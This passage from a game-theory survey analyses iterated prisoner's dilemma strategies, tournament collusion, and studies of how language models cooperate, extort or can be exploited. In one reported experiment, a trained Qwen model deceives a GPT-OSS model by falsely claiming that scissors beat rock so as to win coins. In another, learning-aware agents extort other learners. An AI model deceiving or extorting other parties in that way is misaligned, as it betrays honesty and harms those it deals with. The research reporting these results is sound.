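| 3 | 2.43 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.26 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.57 | 2.29 | 2.22 | 96% |

Tit-for-tat on its own scored between 2.10 and 2.21 in these tournaments, so the leader's success came from its helpers. The helpers also did well, because they could cooperate with one another while noise disrupted cooperation among their rivals. In the larger teams they outscored every rival, even though they let the leader exploit them. So organisers can't solve the problem by eliminating low scorers over several rounds. Rogers and colleagues tried three such formats, and teams of three or more still won between 49% and 100% of the tournaments.

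In the 2004 contest Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs, 112 of the 223 in the field. In the noisy league its leader scored 13% more than the best outside program. The helpers also changed the ranking of everyone else. In the league without noise, Slany and Kienreich report that Grim came fourth, just behind three Southampton programs and slightly ahead of Omega tit-for-tat. Half the programs in the field always defected against outsiders. Grim stops cooperating with such a program after one defection, while Omega lost points by repeatedly trying to restore cooperation.

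The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs in 2005, and more entrants submitted teams. Southampton's leader won the noisy league by 5%, another team's leader came second, and DBS came third. Au recalculated the scores after removing the same number of helpers from each of the three teams. Each removal raised the average score of DBS by about 3.9 points per game and the winner's by only 0.33. Removing nine of each team's 19 helpers was enough to put DBS first. Au and Nau add that DBS did much better than the teams if each leader's score is averaged with its helpers' scores.

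A rule against collusion would be hard to enforce. Slany and Kienreich proved that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. They also looked for collusion in a 2005 league that allowed only one program per entrant, and found two low-ranked programs that appeared to be helping the winner. But the same two programs also let Slany and Kienreich's own entry, Omega, exploit them, and Slany and Kienreich had not arranged this. Omega's moves to restore cooperation had apparently triggered the programs' weakness by chance.

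### Populations in which strategies spread

Copies meet much more often in a population where successful strategies spread. In the study that found evolved handshakes, Knight and colleagues simulated such populations for every pair of 164 strategies. All the players in a population play one another. One player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, then reproduces, and its offspring replaces a player chosen at random. The process repeats until only one strategy remains.

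Knight and colleagues measured how often a strategy takes over a population when it starts as a single newcomer, and how often it survives when a single newcomer arrives. In populations of 14, the best invader was a program trained to score highly in tournaments. It took over the population 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a newcomer with no advantage. The best resister was Collective Strategy, which opens by cooperating and then defecting, cooperates with opponents that open the same way, and defects against everyone else. It survived 99.8% of the time, compared with the 93% expected if the newcomer had no advantage or disadvantage.

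This difference arises because a lone newcomer plays all its games against other strategies, as in a tournament, while each player in an established group of 13 plays 12 of its 13 games against copies of itself. A handshake therefore helps an established group much more than it helps a lone newcomer.

| Strategy | Rank as invader, population of 2 | Rank as invader, population of 14 | Rank as resister, population of 14 |
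|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| Program with an evolved handshake | 7 | 46 | 2 |
| AllD | 2 | 101 | 102 |
| Extortioner (χ = 2) | 43 | 152 | 133 |

In a population of two, success depends only on outscoring the other player, so AllD does very well. In larger populations, AllD and the extortioner fall far down the ranking because they earn little against their own copies.

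Knight and colleagues ran these simulations without noise, and they suspect that noise would make handshakes less dependable. Grim appeared to be the best resister among memory-one strategies, but noise would certainly change that result, because two Grim players can't sustain cooperation under noise.

### Which properties tournaments reward

Of the three properties, adaptiveness helps most directly in tournaments, because they include many opponents that a program can exploit or must stop cooperating with. ISO's high score without either of the other properties is good evidence of this, and so is DBS's record under noise. But a program can win without being adaptive in Hutter's sense. The best trained programs never defect first, so without noise they earn only 3 points a round against AllC, but they still win because they do well against the field as a whole.

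Cooperating with its own copy has almost no effect on a program's tournament result, because the copy is at most one of its many opponents. Glynatsi and colleagues left out games between copies.

One of the trained programs ranks high but can play badly against itself. It is a memory-one strategy with cooperation probabilities of 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12, and it came tenth in Harper and colleagues' tournament without noise. After defecting against a cooperator, it always defects again. Two copies can therefore return to mutual cooperation only after both have defected, and the chance that both then cooperate in the same round is about 1.5%. A single mistaken move lowers the pair's total score by about 300 points on average. Once the noise is low enough, their loss shrinks in proportion to it, so the strategy technically passes Hutter's requirement. But at 1% noise two copies average only 2.09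 points a round, and at 5% they average 1.88, less than two tit-for-tat players do.

Tournaments also don't test whether a strategy induces cooperation, since most entrants have no chance to study it. For example, Danny Champion's program, which came second in Axelrod's second tournament, never retaliates after the first 25 moves as long as the opponent has cooperated in at least 60% of all moves. An opponent who knew this could defect in nearly 40% of rounds and average about 3.8 points per round, while Champion's program earned about 1.8. None of the other entrants knew the rule, so the weakness did little harm. The program still came 12th of 63 in the reruns, after Knight and colleagues had corrected an error in its code.

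Strategies that induce cooperation gain something in tournaments because they tend to punish programs that defect against them. But many strategies that retaliate well enough against a typical field still have a weakness that an informed opponent could exploit. A designer could look for such weaknesses by reversing the training method of Harper and colleagues, which trains one program against a large field. The designer would train many programs against the one strategy under test, then check what that strategy earns against the most successful of them.

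## Other lists of requirements, and when to use them

Some researchers before Hutter also specified what a strategy should do, rather than drawing lessons from tournament winners. Lists of requirements also exist for players who take turns, for evolving populations and for learning programs. These overlap with Hutter's list but serve different purposes, and a strategy can meet the requirements on one list but not those on another.

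### Neill: a fixed rule for unknown opponents

Neill looked for the best fixed rule for a player who knows nothing about its opponents. In his game the players take turns, as vampire bats do when a well-fed bat shares food with a hungry one. Each move after the first forms a pair with the move before it, and both players receive the usual payoffs for that pair.

Taking turns changes which strategies recover from a mistake. Two Pavlov players recover when they move simultaneously, but when they alternate they fall into a repeating six-move cycle. Firm But Fair, which cooperates unless the opponent has just exploited it, recovers when the players alternate but not when they move simultaneously. A designer therefore has to test a strategy in the form of the game it will play.

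Neill's three requirements compare a strategy with AllC and AllD, and each has a weak and a total form:

| Requirement | Weak form | Total form |
|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperating | Earns more against a copy than AllD earns against its copy | Earns as much against a copy as AllC earns against its copy |
| C-exploiting | Earns more against AllC than AllC does | Earns as much against AllC as AllD does |
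| D-unexploitable | Earns more against AllD than AllC does | Earns as much against AllD as AllD does |

On his relative scale, any score above 0 meets the weak form and a score of 1 meets the total form. The scores against AllC and AllD are simply the shares of moves in which the strategy defects. With very rare errors, they are:

| Strategy | Against a copy | Against AllC | Against AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
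| Tit-for-tat | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 − g |
| Pavlov | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Firm But Fair | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AllD | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Firm Pavlov (three-move version) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Neill calls a strategy strongly optimal if it scores 1 against a copy and against AllD, and more than 0 against AllC. He proved that no strategy that looks back only two moves is strongly optimal when there are errors, but his Firm Pavlov, which looks back three moves, is. It plays like tit-for-tat except after its own unprovoked defection, when it defects again if the opponent didn't retaliate and cooperates if the opponent did.

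Firm Pavlov starts exploiting AllC only after its own slip, and a slip by either player ends the exploitation. It therefore exploits AllC a third of the time and averages 3.67 points instead of the possible 5. Hutter equates the last two of Neill's requirements with being adaptive to AllC and AllD, but they are equivalent only in the requirements' total forms.

Neill also measures how badly noise hurts two copies. For every error rate p up to 20%, he divides their shortfall from R by p, and calls the largest result the *noise resistance coefficient*. A strategy with a coefficient of 3 earns at least 3 − 3p against its copy at any of these rates. The coefficient distinguishes between strategies that all meet Hutter's first requirement, which allows the loss to be any fixed multiple of the noise. For example, Firm But Fair has a coefficient of 3. If it cooperated after mutual defection only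 1% of the time, it would still score 1 against a copy when errors are very rare, but its coefficient would be 201.

At the standard payoffs, Neill accepts coefficients up to 3, which means one slip leads to no more than two defections on average, counting the slip itself. Three-move Firm Pavlov fails this stricter test because its coefficient is 5, but versions that look back seven moves or more pass.

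### Whether inducing cooperation protects against AllD

Hutter remarks that a cooperation-inducing strategy is automatically D-unexploitable. This is true of the weak form but not of the total form.

If a strategy cooperates with AllD in a share c of rounds, without noise, AllD averages 1 + 4c per round. If c were 1, AllD would earn 5, the highest possible payoff, so it would be the best reply and the strategy would earn nothing. A strategy that induces cooperation must therefore defect against AllD in at least some rounds, which is all the weak form requires.

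The same reasoning gives a more useful limit on c. A cooperation-inducing strategy earns at least 3 against the best reply, so the best reply earns at most 3. AllD earns 1 + 4c, which can't be more than the best reply earns, so c is at most 1/2.

The total form requires c to be 0. Generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/4 induces cooperation but cooperates with AllD a quarter of the time, so it scores only 0.75 on Neill's scale. A strategy chosen by the second requirement alone could lose up to half a point a round to AllD.

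### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

In earlier work, Christian Hilbe, Arne Traulsen and Karl Sigmund distinguished *partners* from *rivals*. As *Five rules for friendly rivalry* defines them, a partner earns R against a copy, and any opponent who pushes the partner's payoff below R also earns less than R. Partners are essentially Akin's good strategies. A rival never earns less than its opponent. AllD is a rival but not a partner. Generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/4 is a partner, but it isn't a rival because it earns 0.75 against AllD, which earns 2.

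Without errors, tit-for-tat is both. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for strategies that remain both when players make mistakes. They wanted a rule that could end a run of retaliation without leaving its user open to exploitation. Their list has three requirements:

- **Efficiency:** Two copies average R in the limit as errors become rare.
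- **Defensibility:** As long as the strategy makes no errors, no opponent can outscore it by repeating a cycle of moves.
- **Distinguishability:** The strategy earns strictly more than AllC when the two play each other, however rare errors are.

Efficiency and defensibility together imply Hutter's first two requirements. A defensible strategy earns at least half of the pair's points, so its opponent can't average more than 3. If the opponent averages 3, the strategy must average 3 too. The opponent can reach 3 by copying the strategy, so when errors are rare, both players average close to 3 if the opponent plays its best reply.

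No memory-one strategy meets all three requirements. To repair its own mistake safely, a player must know whether its last defection was a mistake or a justified retaliation, and the last round alone doesn't show this. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that look back two rounds, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. *Five rules* calls such strategies *friendly rivals*. Four of the eight also meet the third requirement.

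The four differ only in how they respond after both players slip in the same round. Yi and colleagues chose the one that also recovers from this, and named it TFT-ATFT (tit-for-tat and anti-tit-for-tat). It normally copies the opponent's last move, but after a slip of its own it temporarily does the opposite of that move. In *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, Murase and Baek (2019) reduced its 16 responses to four internal states. After accidentally breaking mutual cooperation, the strategy keeps defecting until the opponent defects, then cooperates twice and goes back to tit-for-tat.

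Two copies, Alice and Bob, repair a slip like this:

| Round | Alice | Bob | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | Alice slips |
| 2 | D | D | Alice does the opposite of Bob's last move; Bob copies hers |
| 3 | C | D | Alice does the opposite of Bob's last move; Bob copies hers |
| 4 | C | C | Alice does the opposite of Bob's last move; Bob copies hers |
| 5 | C | C | Both play tit-for-tat again |

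The pair loses 6 points, so at low noise each copy averages about 3 − 6p, compared with 3 − 2p for contrite tit-for-tat. If Bob played AllC, he would never retaliate, so Alice would keep defecting until one of them slipped. She would average 3.67, as Firm Pavlov does.

Yi and colleagues tested TFT-ATFT in a simulated population with all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. TFT-ATFT took over almost the whole population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures. None of its rivals could remember more than one round, so this result is only weak evidence of how it would do against more complex strategies.

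A strategy that looks back three rounds can recover from a slip with fewer lost points. *Five rules* describes CAPRI, a friendly rival named after its five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for a slip, punish the other player's slip once, recover when someone cooperates after mutual defection, and defect in all other cases. A pair of copies loses only 2 points per slip. Unlike contrite tit-for-tat, CAPRI doesn't need to keep a record of each player's standing, because three rounds of moves are enough.

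### All-or-none strategies

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, wanted requirements that also work for groups of more than two. They set three, for a chosen number of rounds k:

- The strategy keeps cooperating after everyone has cooperated.
- A group of copies needs at most k rounds to correct an error before cooperating again.
- After a round in which the player cooperated and someone else defected, the player defects for at least the next k rounds.

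The second requirement limits how long punishment can last, and the third sets a minimum. Hilbe and colleagues proved that only one kind of behaviour meets all three. The player cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or everyone defected. They call this an *all-or-none* (AON) strategy. With two players and k = 1, it is Pavlov.

For two players, an all-or-none strategy is an equilibrium if k is at least (T − R)/(R − P). At the standard payoffs this threshold is 1, so Pavlov (k = 1) just meets it. With k = 2, an opponent who defects once gains 2 points and then loses 4 over two rounds of mutual defection. But two copies also go through those two rounds after every accident, and together they lose 9 points instead of the 5 that two Pavlov players lose.

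Hilbe and colleagues also checked every deterministic strategy based on the previous two rounds, at 1% noise, in a game where cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. For values of b between 1 and 10 times c, they found only 11 strategies that cooperate with their copies and against which any other strategy of this kind earns less than a copy would. All 11 are all-or-none strategies or close variants.

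TFT-ATFT isn't among them, because it is not quite the best reply to itself when errors occur. A player who defects against it by mistake loses 3 points by following TFT-ATFT's own procedure for restoring cooperation, but only 1 by cooperating immediately and accepting a single retaliation. The difference disappears as errors become rare, which is the case Yi and colleagues considered.

All-or-none players recover well with their copies but not with every cooperative player. After a slip, a player with k = 2 and a tit-for-tat player can get stuck in a four-round cycle, each averaging 1.75 points a round until someone slips again.

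### Powers and Shoham: learning algorithms

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set requirements for programs that must learn to play many different repeated games, not only the prisoner's dilemma:

- **Targeted optimality:** Against any opponent in a chosen set, the program earns within a small margin of the best reply's payoff.
- **Compatibility:** Against a copy, it earns within that margin of what it would get in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
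- **Safety:** Against any opponent, it earns within that margin of the most it could guarantee itself.

The program must reach these payoffs with high probability and within a time limit that can grow only moderately as the margin shrinks, whereas Hutter sets no such limit.

Targeted optimality is nearly the same as Hutter's adaptiveness. In later work, Powers and Shoham considered how to choose the target when the set of opponents includes both Grim and AllC, which no program can tell apart without provoking Grim. One option is to exclude opponents like Grim. Another is to compare the program with the best average payoff still achievable after any opening moves, so that it isn't penalized for mistakes it had to make to learn.

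Compatibility is much weaker than self-cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of AllD satisfy compatibility, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) replaces compatibility with a fairer target: each player should gain as much as possible above its guaranteed payoff, with priority given to the worse-off player's gain. At the standard payoffs, both players get 3.

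Safety has no direct counterpart in Hutter's list. In the prisoner's dilemma it guarantees about 1 point a round, which a player can always get by defecting. Adaptiveness protects a strategy only against simple opponents, and inducing cooperation protects it only against opponents who maximise their own payoff. Neither protects it against a complicated opponent who gives up points to harm it. Powers and Shoham's program handles this case by playing its safest strategy whenever its average falls too low. In this game, that means defecting until the average recovers. A designer could add the same rule to Hutter's program.

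Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) go further in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, requiring both compatibility and low regret against every possible partner. They aim to describe partners that other programs could learn to cooperate with. Low regret nearly rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so this list is better suited to games in which cooperating is already an equilibrium of a single round.

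### Why evolutionary stability is missing

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, any rare newcomer with a different strategy does worse. Hutter leaves this requirement out because, he says, no strategy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma meets it.

If players make no errors, every strategy has a variant that differs from it only in situations that never arise between them. The two earn the same payoff, so selection can't remove the variant, and it may spread by chance, as AllC can among tit-for-tat players.

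Errors change this because they occasionally lead to those untested situations. Hilbe and colleagues cite work showing that a strategy can be stable in games with errors if newcomers are limited in complexity, or if future payoffs count for less than present ones. They also show that all-or-none strategies can be stable when future payoffs count for slightly less and k is large enough.

One reason to leave stability out is that Hutter counts only long-run averages. A newcomer could play differently from the existing strategy for the first ten rounds and identically after that, without changing its average. The result for error-free games doesn't justify leaving stability out, because Hutter's game has noise.

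Biologists also use a weaker standard called *evolutionary robustness*. A strategy is robust if no single newcomer has more than a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N, which is the chance it would have if it were neither better nor worse than the strategy already there. According to *Five rules*, partners are robust in large populations, rivals in small ones, and friendly rivals in both.

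### Where the lists disagree

The first real disagreement is over whose payoff matters. Hutter considers only a strategy's own payoff, while defensibility requires a strategy not to fall behind its opponent. A rival must therefore refuse an extortioner's terms even if the extortioner will never back down, and at χ = 3 it gives up 0.91 points a round by refusing.

The second disagreement is about how far a strategy should exploit AllC. Hutter wants the extra points, so he requires nearly the full 5. Neill and Yi et al. want to keep AllC from spreading, so a small advantage is enough for them. By Neill's formula, a strategy that cooperates perfectly with its copies will keep AllC out if it scores anything above 0 against AllC. A strategy that scores only 0.9 against a copy needs at least 0.07 against AllC.

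These are the long-run payoffs at very low noise, with simultaneous moves:

| Strategy | Against AllC (best 5) | Against a coin-flipper (best 3) | Against AllD (best 1) | Points a pair of copies loses per slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2 |
| TFT-ATFT | 3.67 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Pavlov | 4.00 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 5 |
| All-or-none, k = 2 | 5.00 | 2.63 | 0.67 | 9 |

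The all-or-none strategy does so well against AllC because a single slip starts the exploitation, while ending it takes two slips in a row. None of the four strategies is adaptive in Hutter's sense, since each falls well short against at least one of these opponents. But all except contrite tit-for-tat earn more than AllC when they play against it, which is enough to stop AllC from drifting into their populations.

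### Choosing a list

The choice depends mainly on who the opponents are and what counts as success:

| Situation | Most suitable list | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A program meets copies, informed opponents and simple players, and only its own payoff counts | Hutter's | Add a safety rule for hostile opponents, and check the size of the loss from noise |
| The players take turns and the program must follow a fixed rule | Neill's | Use the total forms if AllC and AllD are common opponents |
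| People need a rule they can announce and follow, and must not fall behind | Efficiency and defensibility | The rule may earn little from simple players |
| Successful strategies spread through a population | Efficiency, defensibility and distinguishability | Test the rule at the expected noise level, since these requirements assume that errors are rare |
| A group has more than two members | The all-or-none requirements | Long punishments are costly when errors are common |
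| One learning program must play many different games | Powers and Shoham's | Replace compatibility with a target that requires cooperation between copies |

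## Applying the tests to learning agents and language models

A memory-one strategy consists of four numbers that a designer can analyse. A neural network trained by trial and error has millions of parameters, and a language model, a program trained to predict text, chooses its moves by continuing a written prompt. No formula gives the best reply to either, so a tester has to measure each property by having the agent play.

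### Measuring a player without a formula

The tester first has to settle what counts as the strategy. For a language model, this includes the model's version, the wording of the prompt, the number of past rounds it can see, and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. The tester then holds all of these fixed, switches off any further training, and runs three sets of games:

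| Property | Opponent | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperating | A separate instance with identical settings | Average payoff at two or more noise levels |
| Cooperation-inducing | Several learners, each trained to maximise its own payoff against the fixed agent | The agent's payoff against the most successful learner |
| Adaptive | A panel such as AllC, AllD, a coin-flipper, tit-for-tat, and generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.4 | The largest shortfall from the best achievable payoff |

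The panel has to be chosen in advance, since no agent can adapt to every partner.

The testing program should add noise by reversing some moves after the agent has chosen them. Without noise, two copies that don't randomise always make the same move, because both see the same history. The test then can't show whether they would recover from a round in which only one defects. Short games have a similar weakness, because at 1% noise a ten-round game has only an 18% chance of containing a reversed move.

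Training an opponent against an agent can prove that the agent is exploitable, but failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that it is safe, because a better learner might find one. Starting some learners from known exploits, such as alternating between cooperation and defection, helps. A quicker first step is to estimate how often the agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, calculate which of the 16 deterministic strategies based only on the previous round's outcome scores best against those rates, and play that strategy against the real agent.

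### Why independent learners end in mutual defection

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat moves that earned it points. Independent learners each maximize their own payoff and treat the opponent as part of a fixed environment. When two new learners move at random, defecting earns each of them 3 points a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so both learn to defect more. When each cooperates only 10% of the time, defecting still earns 1.4 and cooperating 0.3. Once both always defect, a single cooperative move earns one point less than defecting and the opponent doesn't respond to it, so neither has a reason to change.

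Language models often start out cooperative, but self-play can still train them to defect. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families this way, with the game's name removed from the prompt and the moves called A and B. Every model's payoffs started above the level of mutual defection and drifted down to it.

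One of the models they trained, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, can cooperate fully before training. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, ran 100-round games between what appear to be two instances of the same model, and Qwen cooperated in every round. It also did so when the prompt said its partner kept changing, so it may have been playing AllC. Another small model, Phi, cooperated in only 28% of rounds. This evidence is weak because the prompt told the models to act as human decision-makers and the games had no noise.

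### Learning-aware training

Independent learners ignore how their moves affect what the opponent learns. *Learning-aware* training accounts for this effect. In LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent predicts the opponent's next learning steps and calculates how a change in its own strategy would alter them.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that, unlike LOLA, doesn't need to know the opponent's internal parameters. The agent plays a long series of games against a learner that updates its strategy between games, and the agent's reward is its total from the series. A move that loses points in one game can therefore be worthwhile if it changes how the learner plays later.

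Against independent learners, these agents became extortionate, even if they started by always defecting, and the learners ended up cooperating on unfair terms. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two such extortioners against each other, both became cooperative.

Whether the agents cooperated with others like themselves depended on their training partners. Agents trained in a mixed pool of independent and learning-aware players cooperated with other learning-aware players and still extorted independent learners, without being told which type they faced. Agents trained only with other learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other, because none of them saw an opponent learn between games.

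LOLA's success in self-play has a similar explanation. Agents that looked only a few learning steps ahead came to cooperate, but those that looked 20 steps ahead tried to extort each other and did badly.

An independent learner is a rough substitute for a best-responder, so the extortion results suggest that these agents make cooperation worthwhile. However, in games of limited length, the agents first encouraged the learners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end. The main experiments don't include a panel of fixed strategies, so they provide little evidence about adaptiveness.

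Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents against varied opponents. The agents learned to adapt by working out a best reply during play, without changing their parameters. This made them open to extortion, as expected from Hutter's conflict between adapting and inducing cooperation. When two such agents each tried to extort the other, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate. But this doesn't show how a fully trained agent would respond to an extortioner whose strategy never changes.

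Piche and colleagues applied a related method, Advantage Alignment, to language models. A move's *advantage* is how much more the player earns after it than it would on average. Standard training reinforces a move in proportion to the player's own advantage, Aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

Aₜ + βγBₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ,

where Bₜ is the opponent's advantage, the sum runs over the player's earlier rounds k, γ discounts older rounds, and β sets the weight of the extra term. If the player has recently done well, the extra term reinforces moves that help the opponent. If it has done badly, the term reinforces moves that hurt the opponent. The result is a form of reciprocity.

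With this method, copies of Qwen averaged 2.96 points a round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.00 when Piche and colleagues removed the extra term. The trained agents lost the first round to AllD and then defected. They cooperated with AllC, which left them about 2 points a round short of the best payoff. They therefore aren't adaptive in Hutter's sense.

The training isn't fully reliable. Piche and colleagues report that two of their eight runs ended in greedy play. When they tried the method on another model, Olmo 3 7B, in a different game, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed outputs.

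### Language models against their own copies

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, expressed each model's play as four numbers, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They described the outcome to the model and asked for its next move, 50 times for each outcome. They used the standard payoffs and called the moves L and R.

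They classify all five resulting strategies as partners in an endless game without errors. Their definition of a partner allows ties, as Akin's Nash type does, so an opponent may earn as much as a copy would while leaving the strategy with less. If the measured frequencies are exact, adding noise gives these payoffs:

| Model | Cooperation after CC, CD, DC, DD | Against a copy, 1% noise | Against a copy, 5% noise | Against the best reply, 5% noise |
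|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1, 0, 0.02, 0.42 | 2.78 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| GPT-5 | 1, 0, 0.54, 1 | 2.94 | 2.76 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56 | 2.96 | 2.84 | 3.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o fail the test for self-cooperation. GPT-4o plays Grim, and Claude plays Firm But Fair, which doesn't recover from a slip when the players move simultaneously. As slips become rarer, the average payoff for two copies of Firm But Fair approaches 2.75 rather than 3.

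The other three pass, but they differ greatly in how quickly they recover. After a single slip, a pair of Llama copies loses about 4 points, a pair of GPT-5 copies about 6, and a pair of Gemini copies about 27.

Fifty answers per outcome are too few to be sure of a failure like Claude's. If Claude forgave 6% of exploitations, 50 answers would still show no forgiveness about 5% of the time. At that rate, two copies would recover after about 17 rounds on average, and the strategy would pass. The prompts also didn't mention accidental moves, and a model that knew about them might be more forgiving.

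Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied programs written by language models instead of the models' own moves. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. The programs played 1,000-round games with either no noise or 10% noise.

With the plainest prompt and no noise, each model's cooperative programs averaged between 2.98 and 3.00 against one another. These games paired programs of the same type rather than exact copies, so they are only indirect evidence that a program would cooperate with a copy of itself.

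The published results on noise cover only which type of program took over a simulated population of 12. When the population started with equal numbers of each type, aggressive programs took over more often with noise than without it for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. With Claude's plain-prompt programs, the aggressive programs' share of takeovers rose from 2% to 24%. Noise therefore weakened the cooperative programs' position, but these results don't show how much it lowered their payoffs against one another.

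Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected, which Affonso describes as close to tit-for-tat. But if those two rates held in every situation, two copies would cooperate in only 38% of rounds in a long game and average about 2.0 points per round, because each would defect after about 7% of the other's cooperative moves and rarely forgive a defection.

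That calculation probably makes Claude look worse than it is, because Affonso's rates combine several games and many opponents and include final rounds, when defection is more common. Hutter's first requirement concerns the payoff when exact copies play each other with noise, and none of these studies reports that payoff for language models.

### Whether a best-responder would cooperate

The last column of the table for the five models shows what each would earn against an opponent that knew the model's four numbers. The best reply to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 is to defect every time, which leaves each of them with less than 0.7 points a round. An opponent can exploit them this way because both cooperate after mutual defection, as Pavlov does.

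Llama barely passes. At 5% noise, an opponent would lose only about 0.02 points a round by alternating between defection and cooperation. Llama cooperated after being exploited in 13 of 50 answers, so its true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 40%. If the rate is above about 35%, alternating would earn the opponent more than cooperating, even without noise.

These predictions are based on the models' answers about a single past round. A model that sees the whole history might stop forgiving an opponent that never cooperates. When Pal and colleagues showed the models two past rounds, Llama's strategy was no longer a partner. Confirming or refuting the predictions requires training a learner against the model under realistic conditions.

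Piche and colleagues ran that test in a different game. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins worth 10 points each to one player and 1 to the other. They learn which player values the coins more by comparing private rock-paper-scissors hands, and they exchange messages before making proposals. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and give the coins to whoever values them more.

The researchers trained a Qwen model to maximise its own payoff against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. For example, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B would accept this. A single run against GPT-5 Nano had a similar result. When the fixed opponent was an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner came to cooperate.

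This is good evidence that a model can seem cooperative and still fail to induce cooperation. It doesn't show how the same models would do in the prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent can't mislead them with messages. None of the studies described here trained a best-responder against a language model in that game.

Zúñiga Bolívar's results provide a weaker check, because the aggressive programs were not designed to exploit the particular cooperative programs they played. For every combination of model and prompt, aggressive programs earned less against cooperative ones than the cooperative programs earned against one another. With GPT-5.4 Mini and the plain prompt, the aggressive programs earned 1.08 points and the cooperative ones 3.00. The cooperative programs therefore punished ordinary aggression.

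### Language models against simple opponents

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied adaptiveness most directly. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies, without noise. It could see the last ten rounds. Once the model had finished reasoning in each round, the researchers measured which opponent it thought it was facing and how likely it was to choose the best move:

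| Opponent | Correct identification | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | 88% | 83% |
| AllD | 96% | 94% |
| Coin-flipper | 26% | 87% |
| Grim | 21% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 35% |

AllD would score 100% in the last column for all of the first three rows, so the model's results there are less impressive than they look. The result for Grim is misleading, because defection is the best move against Grim only after the model has already defected. The model did learn something about AllC, since its probability of defecting rose from 60% in the first ten rounds to 98% in the last ten.

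Against tit-for-tat, the model's probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. A player who defects in 73% of rounds earns between 1.5 and 1.8 points a round from tit-for-tat in the long run, but could earn 3. The model's largest shortfall on this panel is therefore more than a point a round, so the model isn't adaptive to the panel.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues trace the mistake to the model's own defections. Tit-for-tat copies them, the ten-round record fills with mutual defection, and the model misidentifies tit-for-tat as AllD. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final answer about tit-for-tat was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

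The prompt may have added to the problem. It gave a 70% chance of another round, although every game lasted 30 rounds. At 70%, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns an expected total of 10 points, only slightly more than the 9.8 from alternating between defection and cooperation. Always defecting is still clearly a mistake, since it earns an expected 7.3.

Affonso's results are harder to interpret because the models faced different opponents. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the 16 mostly smaller models also played against one another. A model that reciprocates cooperates less when it meets more defectors, so the two groups' rates aren't directly comparable.

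The cooperation rates after each type of move are more informative. GPT-5 Nano cooperated after 2.1% of cooperative moves and 1.0% of defections, so it plays almost like AllD and must do badly against tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of cooperative moves, which suggests that it seldom exploits AllC.

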